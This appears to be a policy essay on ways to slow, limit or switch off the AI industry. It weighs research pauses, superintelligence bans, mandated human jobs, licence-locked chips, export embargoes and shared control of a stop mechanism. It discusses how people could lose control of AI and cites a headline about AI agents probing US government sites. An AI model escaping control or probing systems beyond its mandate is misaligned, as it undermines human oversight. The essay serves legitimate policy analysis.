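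### How hard it would be to do without

On 20 November, two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives published a report on Chinese AI models that anyone can download. Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor all use such models, and the chairs warned that removing them later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

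The chairs want to keep Chinese models out of federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure, so they have reason to stress how hard removal would be. But they were talking about replacing one AI model with another. If that takes years, doing without AI altogether would presumably take longer, because companies would also have to rehire and retrain the people who used to do the work. A developer also can't recall a model that people have downloaded, so a government would have to find and persuade everyone who uses it.

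Money also ties people to the industry. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. For comparison, Americans owed about $1.3 trillion on subprime mortgages in 2007, when losses on those loans started a worldwide financial crisis.

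The comparison is imperfect because a spending commitment is not a bad loan, and companies could cancel some of the spending. But builders, power companies and lenders are planning around this money, and many pension funds own shares in all five companies. A government that ordered a long halt would face pressure to rescue them, as governments did with the banks in 2008. Investors can stop the industry by refusing to fund it, but the more they have already invested, the more they would lose.

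People's dependence on AI can grow faster than the number of robots. A hospital can start relying on an AI system within a few months, but a company needs years to build a mine that runs without workers. Stopping the industry may therefore become too expensive long before it can operate without people.

### Slowing down AI research

Most current proposals call for acting early, while stopping is still practical, and many focus on AI that builds better AI. Critch thinks the most useful step against losing control of an early AGI would be a law that allows a wide range of AI products but firmly prohibits fully automated AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* partly agrees, saying that AI able to build its own successors might raise the risk of people losing control.

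It is difficult to say what the law should prohibit. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that some companies use the term for any feedback from AI that helps to improve a model, and others only for AI that does all the work itself. Anthropic says that Claude leads 26 per cent of its model research, meaning that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. A ban on research done without people would not affect that work. A company could probably comply with such a ban indefinitely by having one employee approve whatever results the AI produced.

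*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) instead proposes limiting the speed of the process through a US law based on five principles, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes. Companies would have to assess the risks before training or using an advanced model. Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it if it was unsafe. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. A powerful new model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help develop its successor. Companies would also have to meet safety standards before moving to more capable models.

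The waiting period is the most original part. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. A 90-day wait would limit a company to at most about four generations of models a year, however quickly the models worked, and a 60-day wait would limit it to about six. Anthropic already makes its own new models wait 14 days, but that would allow 26 generations a year, so for now the rule serves more to test the idea than to slow development.

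Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of this but doubts that it would constrain companies much. He thinks a company could easily write a risk report that satisfied the law without meaning much. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California law and keeps a separate policy for itself. He also says that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. OpenAI has signed agreements with four evaluators, including METR, but their first assessments each cover a limited part of its work.

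The plan also has a timing problem. Amodei says that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese developers. Two 90-day waits, about six months in total, could use up a small lead if a Chinese company didn't wait as well, though people can do other useful work in the meantime. To address this, Amodei proposes restricting China's access to advanced chips while negotiating with its government. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and large enough to allow some caution.

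One company slowing down alone does little to delay dangerous capabilities. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that this would postpone those capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is a reason to want a law, but Congress has not passed one. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that this could change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses, though the White House may resist.

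A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published a different proposal. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, want society to decide how far AI may exceed human abilities. They argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it could do far more than they could understand, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Companies would have to show adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a set limit, and society could raise the limits as its confidence grew.

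This addresses the worry that owners could lose track of what their companies are doing even if their machines are loyal. But OpenAI wants to base the limits largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect the gains from training models to reason step by step. OpenAI also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

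### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar think slowing down is not enough. Casar answered Amodei's essay by saying, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw AI far more capable than people and systems with certain listed "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

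With a ban, unlike a speed limit, inspectors only have to determine whether a company has built the prohibited thing, not whether it has been careful enough. The objection is that the prohibited thing is hard to define. A list that covers only superintelligence would take effect too late, and a list of warning signs may cover products that people already use. Reason magazine made the second criticism of Bernie Sanders' bill in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). The bill has not become law. Amodei opposes a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

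Neither Amodei's plan nor a limit on research deals with the physical side of the industry. A company with today's models and better robots could keep replacing miners and electricians without breaking any of these rules. The proposals would help mainly by making AI less likely to learn those jobs suddenly, and by giving governments more time to notice if it did.

### Keeping it dependent on purpose

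Another approach is to make sure the industry always needs people. Critch suggests laws that require human involvement in industrial activities, for reasons such as accountability. These laws could go beyond the existing rules for airline pilots and nuclear operators to cover mines, power stations and chip factories.

A law requiring people to do 1 per cent of the work would cap output at 100 times what people could produce on their own, the same limit that applies when machines can't do the last few tasks. A rule requiring just one person in each control room would keep someone able to refuse, but it would not slow the industry in the same way.

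People in required jobs also have to stay good at them. In 2009 the autopilot on an Air France flight over the Atlantic disconnected after ice blocked the plane's speed sensors. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, lost control, and all 228 people on board died. Workers who only watch machines could lose the tacit knowledge that makes them hard to replace, and would then lose much of their power to stop the AI industry.

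The main objection to requiring human workers is cost. A country that requires them will produce less than one that doesn't, and its companies will press for the rule to be dropped. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required somebody to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle. The rule lasted about 30 years, until people with motor cars persuaded Parliament to abolish it.

A cheaper way to achieve something similar would be to build a lock into chips. In 2024, researchers at RAND described how manufacturers could make processors that slow down or stop unless their owners renew a licence. Data centres would then depend on whoever issued the licences, even if robots did all the work. No such system operates on a large scale, and anyone who stole the licensing keys could do enormous damage. The system would also become ineffective once machines could make chips without the lock.

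Deliberately keeping AI systems dependent could also turn them against people, as Yamakawa warned. That isn't a good reason to give up the power to stop AI, but it suggests that dependence works best if the systems are also reasonably well aligned.

### Industries that serve only people

Critch puts most of his effort into a more unusual remedy, strengthening the human economy of hospitals, farms and schools. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he describes the aim as regulatory capture by humanity, with people acting as a special interest group against machines.

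He expects that hospitals, farms and schools would lobby for policies that keep people alive and well, because they would go out of business without people. He also expects that if these industries gained a lot from AI over the next five years or so, people would be more productive and better able to keep up. He prefers health care partly because it is less likely to alarm other countries. If China's hospitals became much better than America's, Americans would worry less than if China had made the same progress in education or entertainment, which can serve as propaganda. Critch runs a company that makes AI for health care, so he has a financial interest in this advice.

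The obvious objection is that industries run by machines would buy up the resources that human industries need. The electricity market already shows how this could happen. An AI processor rents for roughly $2 an hour and, including cooling, uses about 1.5 kilowatt-hours in that time. An owner who has already bought the processor could pay ten times the usual American industrial price for electricity and still cover the bill from the rent, while a hospital whose electricity price rose tenfold would close wards.

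But governments can let an industry keep resources even when others would pay more for them. Farming makes up little more than 1 per cent of the European Union's economy but receives around a third of the EU's budget. European countries also plan to supply homes and hospitals first if gas runs short, even if factories offer to pay more. So a small industry can hold on to land, money and energy for decades if enough voters want it to.

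That makes Critch's idea more plausible than the objection suggests, but also dependent on voters. Farmers keep their subsidies because politicians want their votes. If governments stopped needing their citizens, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, the hospitals would lose their protection around the time they needed it most. Critch's remedy therefore works better alongside limits on the machine economy than in place of them, and he says that laws, businesses and social movements should support one another.

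### Would some country say yes?

Binder's argument against bans is a challenge to all of these proposals. An automated economy could be built almost anywhere and would be extremely profitable. If one US state banned the robots, companies would build in the next one. If the United States banned them and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industry. Even if both countries banned them, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the robots and the AI. The temptation to build them would never go away, and Binder concludes that "someone would say yes".

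The weakest part of this argument is "almost anywhere", because very few companies can make advanced chips. Most of them are in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, and they rely on machines and materials from the Netherlands, Japan and Germany. If the governments of these countries agreed, they could refuse to supply a country that allowed the robots.

How much this would hurt depends on how many chips such a country needed. In Binder's model, a server with eight AI chips can do as much thinking as about 130 people. Matching the thinking of 10 million people would take about 77,000 servers, or 615,000 chips. That is a small fraction of what Nvidia sells in a year, so a country could perhaps buy them before an embargo began or smuggle them in afterwards. The Center for a New American Security, a research organisation in Washington, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and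 several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

But if the country's economy doubled every year, it would need 20 million chips after five years, and it would also have to replace chips as they failed. An embargo would therefore do little to prevent the first robot factories, but it would do a great deal to prevent an industrial explosion. If a server could do the work of far more than 130 people, the embargo would have to be much stricter.

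China is the main exception, because it makes its own chips, though they are less advanced. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of the kind of lithography machine that ASML makes, but the prototype had not yet produced working chips. Once a second country can make all the equipment needed to produce chips, the other suppliers can no longer enforce a ban without its agreement.

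Neither the US nor China seems likely to agree for now. In September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping promised to share information about the dangers of AI, and the two countries are setting up a hotline for reporting incidents. But Trump said the US would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*), and Xi called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The proposal probably encouraged that reaction, since it asks China to cooperate while trying to deny it advanced chips.

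Governments just as hostile to each other have limited dangerous technologies before. Anthropic has suggested a worldwide arrangement for slowing AI, and Scientific American reports that the company offered the agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty on those missiles in 1987 and had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them by 1991, while each side's inspectors monitored the other. The treaty collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of breaking it.

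Other treaties have a mixed record. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Soviet Union signed the treaty against biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly built up an enormous weapons programme. Agreements seem to work best when each side can check the other. Data centres are at least as easy to see as missile bases, but it is harder to check what runs inside them.

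AI also differs from nuclear weapons in that a country might become richer by defying a ban on robots, which supports Binder's view. North Korea defied other countries by building a bomb and became poorer because they cut off its trade. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls Anthropic's proposal an extremely complex form of arms control, because several companies in several countries would have to agree to it.

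Binder is probably right that no ban would last for ever, but even a temporary ban that didn't cover everyone could gain time. A defiant country that started with 1 per cent of world output and doubled its output every year would take about seven years to match everybody else, even if it could get all the chips it wanted. Others would see that happening and could embargo, threaten or bargain with it. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

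### Who would hold the switch

Any strong means of stopping AI gives power to whoever controls that means. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, makes this objection to Amodei's plan, according to Freedom Bunker. He says Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He adds that rules for leading companies would favor those that can afford many lawyers and help them keep newcomers out. OpenAI similarly argues that competition between companies keeps power from becoming too concentrated, though OpenAI benefits if governments believe this.

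The power to stop something is normally much weaker than the power to run it. A safety inspector who can close a factory can't order it to make weapons. But if a country could not live without its AI systems, an official who could switch them off could demand almost anything in return for leaving them on. As people depend more on the industry, they would have more need for a way to switch it off, but giving anyone that power would become more dangerous.

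Sharing the switch reduces this danger. Suppose five governments or agencies each have an 80 per cent chance of acting when AI has to be stopped, and a 5 per cent chance of trying to misuse the power. The table shows what happens if they decide independently.

| Rule | Stops AI when necessary | Somebody misuses the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can stop it | 99.97 per cent | 23 per cent |
| Three of the five must agree | 94 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
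| All five must agree | 33 per cent | Almost never |

A majority rule looks far better than either extreme, but real governments don't decide independently. All five could hesitate together because they would face the same lobbying from the same few companies, the same fear of falling behind, and the same hospitals and banks asking them not to switch anything off.
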